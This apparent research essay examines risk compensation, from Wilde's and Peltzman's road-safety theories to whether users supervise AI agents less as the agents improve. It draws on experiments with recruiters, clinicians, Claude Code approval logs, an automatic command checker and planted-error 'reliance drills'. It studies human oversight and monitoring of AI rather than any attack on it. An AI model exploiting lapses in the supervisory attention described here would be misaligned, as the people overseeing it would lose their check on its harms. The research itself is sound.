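| Unchanged | Still lower | Contradicts Wilde |
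| Lower | Lower by the same proportion | Fits Wilde, but the device may also have worked directly |
| Lower | Back at its old level | Contradicts Wilde |

A single result in the first row would show full cancellation for one device. To support Wilde's theory, researchers would need to find the same result for many devices, and also find that harm changes with the target level of risk when incentives change that target. None of the studies described here measured the target, the intrinsic gain and the long-term harm together.

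So far, the road evidence supports risk compensation but not risk homeostasis. Drivers used up part of the benefit of studded tyres and better acceleration, and little or none of the benefit of seat belts, while pedestrians may have more than cancelled the benefit of painted crosswalks. Full cancellation may happen in particular cases, but the long fall in deaths is very strong evidence that it isn't the general rule. We still don't know whether people have a stable target level of risk at all.

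## Why offsets are large in some cases and small in others

Drivers gave up most of the extra margin that a more powerful car offered, but hardly responded to seat belts. A fixed target level of risk can't easily explain both, because it should push f towards -1 in every case. Economists and psychologists have proposed other accounts of driving that allow f to vary.

### Danger as a price

O'Neill (1977) modelled a driver who weighs the time saved by speed against the expected loss from a crash. Koornstra (1991), in *Strategies in Behaviour Modification*, summarises the implication that a rational driver goes somewhat faster if a safety improvement makes speed less dangerous. How much faster depends on how quickly the benefit of extra speed diminishes, as with the smoker and the safer cigarette.

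Let v be how intensively someone uses a system, k the risk of an accident per unit of use, and L the user's loss from an accident. The expected loss is kvL. The user should keep increasing v until the benefit of one more unit falls to kL, the expected loss it adds.

Suppose the benefit is a·ln(v), where a is a constant, so that each doubling of use is worth the same amount. An extra unit of use is then worth a/v. Setting this equal to kL gives v = a/(kL), so the total risk, kv, is a/L. This doesn't depend on k, so increased use exactly cancels any safety gain.

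If the benefit is instead 2a·√v, the value of an extra unit falls more slowly, as a/√v. The best choice is then v = a²/(kL)², and total risk is a²/(kL²). Because k is in the denominator, lowering k by making each use safer increases total risk.

If v has already reached a ceiling, people keep the whole safety gain. Someone who has no more work to delegate, or who can't drive any faster, can't respond to the gain by doing more.

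The table applies this to the invented AI agent from earlier, whose user leaves 100 actions a day unreviewed. The developer halves the failure rate from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. In the first three rows, *a* has whatever value makes leaving 100 actions unreviewed the best choice before the fix.

| Benefit of use | Unreviewed actions a day after the fix | Harms a day (0.20 before) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
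| -a/v (fades quickly) | 141 | 0.14 | -0.4 |
| a·ln(v) | 200 | 0.20 | -1 |
| 2a·√v (fades slowly) | 400 | 0.40 | -3 |
| Any of these, with a ceiling of 100 actions | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |

Constant risk is therefore one special case. It arises when a user weighs costs and benefits and the benefit function happens to have the right shape, even if the user has no risk thermostat.

The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib in 2023, compares this to the law of demand. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, but they don't necessarily spend more in total. Here, expected loss per use corresponds to price, and total risk corresponds to total spending. If a 1% fall in expected loss per use increases use by 1%, the elasticity of demand is 1 and total risk stays about the same. For small improvements, f is roughly the negative of the elasticity.

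Saving time on a journey is like the case in the first row of the table. Suppose a driver covers 60 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, and the risk of a crash on the trip is proportional to speed. The road is then rebuilt, which halves the risk at every speed. If the driver values time and avoiding a crash as much as before, the best speed rises by 41%, to 85 kilometres an hour. The risk per trip still falls by 29%, but the trip now takes only 42 minutes, so the risk per hour is unchanged. This driver would match Wilde's prediction without having a target level of risk.

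Real drivers can't be doing only this, since deaths per hour have fallen so much. Speed limits and traffic also stop people from choosing whatever speed they like. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* objects that the model exaggerates how much people care about time. Evans mentions a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants were driving around just to keep cool in the air conditioning. He also finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver deciding to speed up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45.

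These are good objections to a model in which time is the only benefit, but v could also stand for fun or lack of effort. One could then explain any value of f by choosing a suitable benefit curve, much as Wilde can explain any accident rate by moving the target. The model does make one testable prediction. Because k and L appear only as a product in the user's choice, halving the chance of an accident should change behaviour exactly as much as halving its cost. Jackson's simulator drivers had about half as many accidents when each cost four times as much, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5. If that is right, the same drivers should keep about half of a small safety gain.

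### Peltzman's finding

Peltzman's 1975 study examined American rules from the 1960s that required seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman compared actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the rules. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did.

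The economic account can produce this pattern. A padded panel reduces L, the driver's loss from a crash, but doesn't change k. With the a·ln(v) benefit, halving L doubles the number of crashes. The driver's expected loss stays the same, but a pedestrian gets no protection from the padding and is twice as likely to be hit.

Studies disagree about how much drivers offset car safety regulation. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset but concluded that the engineering benefits seemed to "swamp" it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the offset was large enough to matter, although their estimates were imprecise. Because the estimates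 vary this much with the data and the model, they are weak evidence for full cancellation.

The explanation also has problems. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety policy* points out that if drivers became more reckless, pedestrians should have responded by taking more care. Evans adds that drivers were unlikely to respond much to most of the required features because they could hardly see them. Drivers could see seat belts, but they have shown little response to those.

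Peltzman has since become fairly relaxed about his estimate. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. This is true of many critics, but the size was the most striking part of his original claim.

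Researchers still disagree about how to measure offsets. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) argues that police crash reports can't be used to measure a safety device's full effect, because they leave out everyone who avoided a crash. A device might make crashes more survivable but also more common, and the reports would show only the first effect. Laboratory tests have a different flaw, which is that participants face no real danger. Maheshri and Winston prefer statewide totals, which include people who didn't crash but can't show which drivers changed their behaviour.

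### Racing drivers

Motor racing avoids some of these problems. The danger is real, the same drivers race on the same tracks year after year, and officials record every crash. Drivers can also gain a lot from a little extra risk, so one might expect large offsets.

Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), it used races from 1972 to 1993 and found that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars improved. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports Andrew Maness's later study of 662 races from 1994 to 2013, in which a 10% improvement increased recklessness by up to 3.8%.

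These studies, often cited as strong support for Peltzman, are good evidence that drivers compensate, but the offset they show is small. If "10% safer" means a crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver, and crashes rise by 2%, injuries still fall by about 8%, so f is about -0.2. Even with Maness's highest figure, f is only about -0.3.

One possible reason is that a racing driver who crashes usually loses the race and wrecks an expensive car, however good the safety equipment is. Suppose injury makes up a fifth of a driver's expected loss from a crash, L. Equipment that removes 10% of the injury risk then reduces L by only 2%, and with the a·ln(v) benefit, crashes rise by about 2%, as Sobel and Nesbit found. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much drivers fear each part of the loss.

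Formula One drivers seem to have responded much more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is full cancellation. The estimated response was larger when only changes in the chance of dying in an accident were considered. Perhaps death was a bigger part of L for these drivers. Whatever the reason, f can differ greatly even between two groups of professional racing drivers.

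### Drivers who feel no risk

The economic account assumes that people have some idea of the danger they are in. Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed in 1976 that drivers normally feel they are in no danger. In their zero-risk model, drivers have various motives for going faster, such as pleasure or showing off, and they slow down only when they start to notice a risk. Until then, they feel no risk to weigh against anything else.

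A driver who thinks she could get round a bend at 80 kilometres an hour might drive it at 65 and feel completely safe. If a new surface raises her estimate to 90, she may drive at 75 and feel just as safe. She has then used up some of the benefit without deciding to accept any danger. Better headlights or tyres should have a similar effect, but an airbag shouldn't, because it doesn't change how fast she thinks she can take the bend.

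The model also has no mechanism that reliably brings harm back to a fixed level. Each time a driver takes a bend safely, she learns that her speed was fine, so her speed can gradually increase. Ice or spilled gravel may one day reduce the highest safe speed by more than her margin. Summala recommended speed limits because drivers can't safely find that speed by trial and error.

Ray Fuller, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, began in 1984 with the related idea that drivers try to avoid unpleasant experiences, including near misses, but also put off unwelcome actions such as slowing down. If nothing bad happens when they delay, they learn to delay longer. With a safer system, delay would end badly less often, which could encourage more of it.

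Fuller later developed a model in which drivers try to keep the difficulty of the task within a range they find comfortable. Difficulty depends on the gap between what the road demands and what the driver can do at that moment. If better steering makes driving easier, drivers may speed up or start a phone call, which makes the task about as difficult as before. In this model, tired drivers would make the task easier.

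Some of the evidence Evans reviews fits Fuller's theory that drivers respond to how difficult driving is. Fuller had 12 army drivers follow another truck for 11 hours a day, and they left longer gaps as they became exhausted. Other drivers leave longer gaps when they have passengers, who may distract them. A theory based on perceived risk could also explain both results. Devices that make a crash less harmful but driving no easier should distinguish the two theories, because under Fuller's theory drivers have no reason to respond to them.

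The table compares what the four accounts predict when a system becomes safer.

| Account | A change that makes the task easier or less risky | A change that only makes accidents less harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Risk homeostasis | Harm per hour returns to its old level | Harm per hour returns to its old level |
| Economic | People do more, and harm may fall, stay the same or rise | People do more if injury is a large part of what they fear |
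| Zero-risk | People go faster but keep a margin that feels safe | Little or no response |
| Task difficulty | People go faster or pay less attention | Little or no response |

The seat-belt results fit the last two rows best, and the Formula One results fit the first two. One model is unlikely to describe both commuters and racing drivers. Evans notes that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the rate of ordinary drivers over the same distance.

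### When people compensate

Hedlund identified four factors that affect whether people compensate for a safety measure: whether they notice it, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much freedom they have to do so. For example, drivers don't notice a beam hidden inside a car door. They have no reason to speed up if they gain nothing from arriving early, and they can't speed up in a traffic jam.

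Evans found no case in which a change that road users couldn't notice had produced a measurable response. Users might read about the change or hear of fewer injuries, but he thought this would have only a tiny effect. He also noted that studies can only set an upper limit on the size of a response, so "no measurable response" doesn't mean zero.

He also found little response to visible measures that affect only how badly people are hurt. He compares this to the view in criminology that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He suggests that a likely 20-dollar fine does more to control speed than the relationship between speed and death. By contrast, he expects better braking, handling and grip to make people drive faster or relax more, and so to improve safety less than engineers calculate.

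Changing what people perceive can also make them safer. In one British experiment, Denton painted bars across a road at smaller and smaller intervals, so that drivers thought they were going faster than they were. They slowed down, and crashes fell, although the road itself was no safer.

These findings suggest that the offset for an AI agent depends on the kind of fix as well as its size. Users may notice within days that an agent has stopped making small mistakes, and give it more freedom. But they have little reason to change their behavior when the developer removes a rare, disastrous failure they have never seen, unless the developer advertises the fix.

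### Who benefits from the offset

People can benefit from a fix even if they cancel its whole safety gain, as the agent's user did by getting twice the work done for the same harm. Henderson argued at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results that driving more intensely benefits drivers by saving them time. Peltzman asked whether the law had achieved its goal, which is a different question from whether drivers were better off.

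In the a·ln(v) example, suppose each of the agent's failures costs its user 100 dollars. The user loses an average of 20 dollars a day to failures both before and after the fix. But after the fix, the user allows twice as many unreviewed actions and gains about 14 dollars a day from them, so the fix is valuable even though it doesn't reduce harm.

If the user believes the fix lowered the failure rate but it didn't, the extra failures cost 20 dollars a day, while the benefit is still 14 dollars.

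Whether the extra use is worthwhile overall also depends on who gets hurt. A post at Cafe Hayek (2006) makes this point about Peltzman's original result, in which pedestrians and cyclists bear some of the harm from drivers' choices. Similarly, Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that after NASCAR introduced a major safety rule, there were more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews, who don't get the benefit of driving faster.

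Suppose each failure of the agent also costs one of the user's customers 100 dollars. With the a·ln(v) benefit, the customers lose as much after the fix as before, and the user gets the entire gain. With the 2a·√v benefit, the customers' losses double. But a user who bears none of the harm had no reason to hold back and was presumably already leaving everything unreviewed, so the model predicts that the customers would get the full benefit of the fix.

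## Do AI users check less as systems become more reliable?

Most AI users bear some of the harm from the mistakes they miss, so a system's reliability affects how much checking is worth to them. Suppose an agent gets 2 actions in 100 wrong, and each missed mistake costs its user $100. Checking an action takes $1 of the user's time and catches nine in ten mistakes. Checking saves an average of $1.80 per action, so the user checks every action.

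The developer then cuts the failure rate to 1 in 200. Checking still costs a dollar but now saves only 45 cents, so the user sensibly stops. The total cost per action, including time, falls from $1.20 to 50 cents. But the number of mistakes that get through rises from 2 to 5 per 1,000 actions, so f is -3.

This user relies more on a better system and is right to do so. Another user might stop checking when the failure rate has fallen only to 1.5 in 100, although each dollar spent on checking would still save $1.35. That user's reliance has grown faster than the system's reliability. A third user might keep checking everything but, after weeks of seeing almost no mistakes, catch only half of those that remain. This user has lost attention, or perhaps skill, without deciding to take any risk.

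An operator's records would show the same fall in checking for the first two users and no change for the third. They wouldn't show whether there was an offset, because that requires comparing total harm before and after. Harm rises in all three cases, but only because checking used to catch so many mistakes. If checking had caught only one in ten, the mistakes getting through would have fallen from 18 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, even though the first user stopped checking.

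### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on this question predates today's AI agents. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each one had a right answer. Recruiters got their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

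Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to get recommendations from an AI that was right 75% of the time, one that was right 85% of the time, a perfect one, or none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and had eight practice rounds with it. Those with the 85% system followed its advice more often than those with the 75% system and spent less time on each application. They were also less accurate, at least on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

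Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a user can be certain of the right answer by making an effort. If being right is worth 1 and the effort subtracts 0.1, a recruiter whose AI leaves her 85% sure will make the effort and get every answer right. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, the effort isn't worth it, so she skips it and is wrong 5% of the time. In the model, effort makes people perfect, but real recruiters make mistakes even when they try. Dell'Acqua says a less extreme assumption would not remove the basic tension.

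The behavioural economics writer Jason Collins doubts the result. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he reads the figures as 72.3% correct decisions without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the stronger one. The error rate was therefore 24.6% with the weaker system and 25.6% with the stronger one, although the stronger AI itself made 40% fewer errors. If that 40% fall is the intrinsic gain, f is about -1.1.

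Of the AI experiments, this one comes closest to full cancellation, but the estimate is very uncertain. About 40 recruiters in each group made 32 scored decisions each, so chance could easily move the difference by three percentage points either way. That alone could put f anywhere from about -0.8 to -1.4. The intrinsic gain is also a guess, because recruiters who sometimes overruled good advice would not have kept the full 40% even if their behaviour had stayed the same.

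Carelessness can't be the whole explanation either. The recruiters spent less time on each application, so they may have overruled the stronger AI carelessly, but as Collins points out, they would have done better to accept all its recommendations. That would have made them right 85% of the time, about 11 percentage points more often than they were.

Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as numbers. Participants were told that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", and nobody knows which words mattered. Collins expects the difference in accuracy not to replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The experiment therefore seems to be decent evidence that people work less hard alongside a better AI, but weak evidence that they lose the whole benefit.

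### Newer experiments that vary accuracy

More recent experiments suggest that people often rely too little on accurate systems. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, with help from a lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.57 with the weaker detector and 0.76 with the stronger one, which would have scored 0.90 alone.

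People kept a little over half of the improvement, which would put f between -0.4 and -0.5 if the detector's own improvement is the intrinsic gain. They lost the rest because they distrusted the detector, so the negative f does not reflect greater risk-taking. They departed from the detector more when it was more confident, especially when it classified someone as lying.

People also underreacted to the failure rate in a betting experiment. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

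If people expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the chance to use it was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the version. Bids differed by only 6 cents between the most and least reliable versions, although the value differed by 20. Some people may have doubted their ability to write a good prompt, which would lower bids for every version. Still, the bids show no sign that reliance grew faster than reliability. Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use the tool, not errors or harm, and nobody could check the tool's work before paying, so f can't be calculated.

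*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulates nurses using AI advice and shows what such a weak response would mean for errors. It uses data on how people rely on AI, and assumes that average reliance rises by only about 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Novices' predicted error rate on complex tasks then falls from 41% to 9%. This 78% fall is close to the 80% fall in the AI's own errors, so f is only just below 0. The result depends on the assumed rise in reliance, which might be larger among real nurses.

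### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can readily follow bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

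The experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the later mistakes, because every reader saw them and no comparison group saw an early error. It also measured errors at only one level of AI quality, so it doesn't show how errors change as the AI improves.

The effects were much smaller in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with just over 220 dermatologists. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by about 7. If those effects stayed the same, advice that was right 80% of the time would raise accuracy by 1 point, and advice that was right 90% of the time would raise it by 2. The loss from incorrect advice would have to grow from 7 points to 17 to cancel the gain from moving from 80% to 90%. Whether it would grow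 is unknown, because the dermatologists saw only one level of AI quality.

People may also search for information less when an AI is available. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions with AI access checked facts significantly less and did worse. The experiment compared having AI access with having none, so it is evidence about the effect of adopting a system rather than improving one.

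Rare mistakes are harder to spot, even for someone who is trying. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed a larger share of their targets when targets were rarer. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. People checking an AI's work might well miss a larger share of its mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

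If a better system made 20 mistakes per 1,000 answers instead of 100, but its checkers missed 60% of them instead of 30%, the number that got through would still fall from 30 to 12. That is a 60% reduction, with an f of -0.25.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

Laboratory studies last about an hour, but Anthropic has records of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, over hundreds of sessions. By default the agent asks permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

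Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), and more experienced users in about 9%. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, but users who have switched approvals off can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Anthropic therefore thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise and have not necessarily supervised less.

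The shift away from approving by hand could explain the whole rise in interruptions only under rather extreme assumptions. If sessions were of similar length and each method had a fixed interruption rate, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when not. So experienced users probably interrupt more whichever method they use, which supports Anthropic's reading.

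But users don't always interrupt as a safety check. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have started out more trusting, or more skilled at programming, than those who give up after ten.

The records also only partly separate the effect of users' experience from that of the models' reliability, because the models improved while people were using them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have been gradually gaining trust or taking on more ambitious projects.

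Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop in interventions could easily be justified reliance, since a better agent needs less correcting. But all of this evidence is about behaviour, and calculating f would require a count of harmful actions before and after.

### How much were people catching?

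Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands when approving them by hand. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was about. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

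The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fading attention, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The testers were also working on someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most prompts are presumably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to scrutinise some things.

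If people catch so few dangerous actions, they can't undo much of a fix's benefit by no longer checking. If checking catches a share c of dangerous actions, a fix removes a share s, and everyone then stops checking, harm is (1 - s)/(1 - c) times its old level. With c at 13.6%, a fix that removes half the dangerous actions still reduces harm by 42%, and f is only -0.16. Less checking can cancel the whole gain only if people were catching at least as large a share of dangerous actions as the fix removes.

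Users could still cancel the gain by giving the agent more to do. The automatic checker let through 116 commands, compared with 910 for the testers, so users would need to generate nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to bring harm back to its earlier level. Anthropic reports that business users who switched to the checker completed about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands rose in proportion, harm would fall by 84% rather than 87%, which makes f about -0.04.

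That estimate depends on several assumptions, because the commands were planted, users chose whether to switch, and a code change is a poor proxy for a dangerous command. But the example shows how harm can fall even as users review fewer actions, because a better check has replaced their review.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Another AI model graded the severity. This comes closer to measuring harm than the other studies do, but the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, for example, serious harm would be slightly more common with the checker, at 7.2 sessions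 in 10,000 against 6.3. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Partial driving automation

With anti-lock brakes, the driver still does all the driving, but a partially automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. This is the closest road equivalent to supervising an AI agent, and the supervisor's attention matters far more than it did for the coding testers.

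In an invented example, a driver without automation has 10 crashes over a certain distance. Over the same distance, the automation makes 40 mistakes that would each cause a crash if the driver didn't intervene. A driver who corrects 90% of them has 4 crashes, 60% fewer than without automation. A driver whose attention drifts, and who corrects only 70%, has 12 crashes, which is more than without automation and gives an f of -1.33.

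This kind of failure has happened in practice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) cites a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the human in the driver's seat had been watching the road. Dell'Acqua mentions an American government investigation into a series of crashes, some fatal, involving Tesla's Autopilot.

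Crashes like these show that an inattentive supervisor can let a deadly mistake through. They don't show that inattention offsets automation's safety gains overall, because a list of crashes leaves out the ones that automation prevented. Measuring where drivers look would not be enough to show this either. A driver who looks away twice as often might still be safer if the car makes a tenth as many mistakes, but might be in more danger if most of the remaining mistakes need a quick response.

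### Warnings and reassurance

Some safety features try to make people check an AI's answers rather than change the AI itself. *Safety Nudges*, a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University, sends each chatbot answer to a second AI. It puts a green label under the answer if the second AI finds no problem, and a yellow or red one if it does. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) followed 45 frequent chatbot users for a week with the labels hidden and a week with them visible.

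All but one of the users said the tool made them more aware of possible harms, yet they reported checking less in the second week. Their frequency ratings on a five-point scale fell for all five habits in the survey, including verifying important information elsewhere, but only the drop in seeking alternative viewpoints was statistically significant.

The chat records show a slight difference in the opposite direction, which was also not significant. Users questioned, corrected or asked for sources after 10.8% of visibly flagged answers, compared with 8.7% of the answers that the tool had secretly flagged in the first week. Corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, while requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%.

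The result may be mixed because warnings about some answers reassure users about the rest. One user felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another said that without the tool, "I sometimes don't think to check." This reassurance is not fully justified, because in a test on 100 conversations, the second AI agreed with the researchers about whether there was a problem only 75% of the time.

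A hypothetical user catches 30 of every 100 wrong answers unaided. With a tool that flags 60 of the 100, the user catches half of the flagged answers. If the user checked the other 40 as carefully as before, they would catch 12 of them, for a total of 42. But if green labels make the user relax and catch only 4 of the 40, the total is 34. The tool still helps, but the user catches 4 more wrong answers than they would unaided instead of 12 more. Less careful checking has cancelled two-thirds of the tool's benefit, so f is about -0.67.

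Elangovan and colleagues didn't count the wrong answers that users acted on, so their field study can't provide such a figure. It also had no control group, and its two survey questions covered different periods. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 users said they checked chatbot answers more than they had before it. If these reports are accurate, using the tool led some people to check more afterward, even though it made checking feel less necessary while it was running.

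How much people check seems to depend heavily on what a feature displays. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared kinds of AI help in ten fact-checking experiments and found that search results and selected evidence avoided overreliance, while verdicts and confidence scores caused it. A verdict gives people a reason not to check the evidence themselves. Links to sources might work like evidence if people open them, but unopened links could reassure people just as a verdict does.

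People in such experiments can overrely on AI and still do better with its help than without it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI found difficult. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers call this difference overreliance, and they found that people often adopted wrong answers. Averaged over all the questions, though, the help raised accuracy by about 10 points.

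Confidence displays don't always increase reliance either, since the lie detector's users trusted its most confident judgements less. People may accept a confident factual statement but be reluctant to call someone a liar because of a machine's confident judgement.

Wording may matter even when the information is the same. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 students diagnosed an invented disease with AI help. Some read that the AI was "20% wrong", some that it was "80% correct", and some got no information. The researchers conclude that warning people about errors makes them pick up less of the AI's bias. The warning affects errors by changing people's beliefs about the system, while the system stays the same. This result also makes Collins's worry about the wording of the recruiters' instructions more serious.

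### Planting mistakes on purpose

An operator could plant mistakes to test whether its staff still catch them. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own employees. The operator secretly makes the AI worse for a while, for example by instructing it to give a plausible but false diagnosis. Staff who report the mistake pass, and those who accept it may need a warning or more training.

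Under one definition, users are over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better on their own. This restriction is useful because someone who misses a mistake they would have made anyway has lost nothing by trusting the AI. But to apply the definition, an organisation must know how well its staff do without help, and few will have measured that.

Drills have risks. Someone might act on the false advice before anyone steps in, so Hunter and colleagues would never run a drill on live nuclear command systems and would keep drills away from medical emergencies. Staff might become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Frequent drills would also make false advice more common, which might itself keep staff alert, in which case the results would overstate how careful staff would be without drills.

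The test with 1,053 coders was in effect a large reliance drill, which measures how many planted mistakes people catch (c in the formula above). It doesn't measure how often the real system fails or how much work people give it, so people may do poorly on the drill even if the system causes very little harm.

### No sign of a stable target

The table sets out what the main studies measured and whether they give a value for f.

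| Study | What it measured | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua, recruiters | Effort and errors | About -1.1, very uncertain |
| Loconte and colleagues, lie detection | Errors | About -0.4 to -0.5, through distrust |
| Anthis and colleagues, diagrams | Willingness to use the AI | None |
| *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* | Simulated errors | Just below 0, by assumption |
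| Anthropic, experience with Claude Code | Approvals and interruptions | None |
| Anthropic, automatic checker | Dangerous commands caught, and harm in flagged sessions | About -0.04, on strong assumptions |
| Elangovan and colleagues, chatbot warnings | Reported and recorded checking | None |

None of these studies shows that users maintain a stable target level of risk, and none measured how much risk users were willing to accept. Users could be checking less to stay at such a target, but they could equally be sensibly saving time, trusting the system too much or getting bored.

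Reactions to errors don't fit risk homeostasis well either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers trusted an imperfect AI less once they had feedback on its performance, which is ordinary learning. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites earlier research in which trust fell quickly after an error and was often hard to restore, even when the system then performed steadily. Wilde's loop allows for delays, but it doesn't obviously explain why people would become cautious faster than they relax.

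The recruiters come closest to Wilde's prediction, because their error rates were so similar: 27.7% without AI, 24.6% with the weaker system and 25.6% with the stronger one. But recruiters who mostly trusted their own judgement would produce the same pattern, because the quality of the AI's advice would matter little to them. A larger bonus for accuracy could help separate the two explanations. If the recruiters were aiming for a certain error rate, the bonus should lower their errors with either system, and the better AI should still make no difference. Dell'Acqua offered every recruiter the same bonus scheme, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

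## Do AI operators and developers spend safety gains on more risk?

A company can write down its target level of risk, while a driver's target, if she has one, exists only in her head. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

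Outsiders also affect how much risk a company takes. A competitor's launch makes waiting more expensive, an insurer can refuse to cover a product, and a regulator can ban it. Wilde would count these among the costs and benefits that set the target level of risk. But drivers can be hurt in their own crashes, whereas most of the people an AI system harms may have no connection to its developer or operator. A company can therefore accept risks that it would refuse if it bore all the harm.

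Organisations also get better feedback than drivers do. An operator with thousands of users can count failures every week and adjust its controls, so in this respect Wilde's loop suits a large company better than a motorist. It works much less well for catastrophes, because no developer can go through enough of them to learn the right level of caution.

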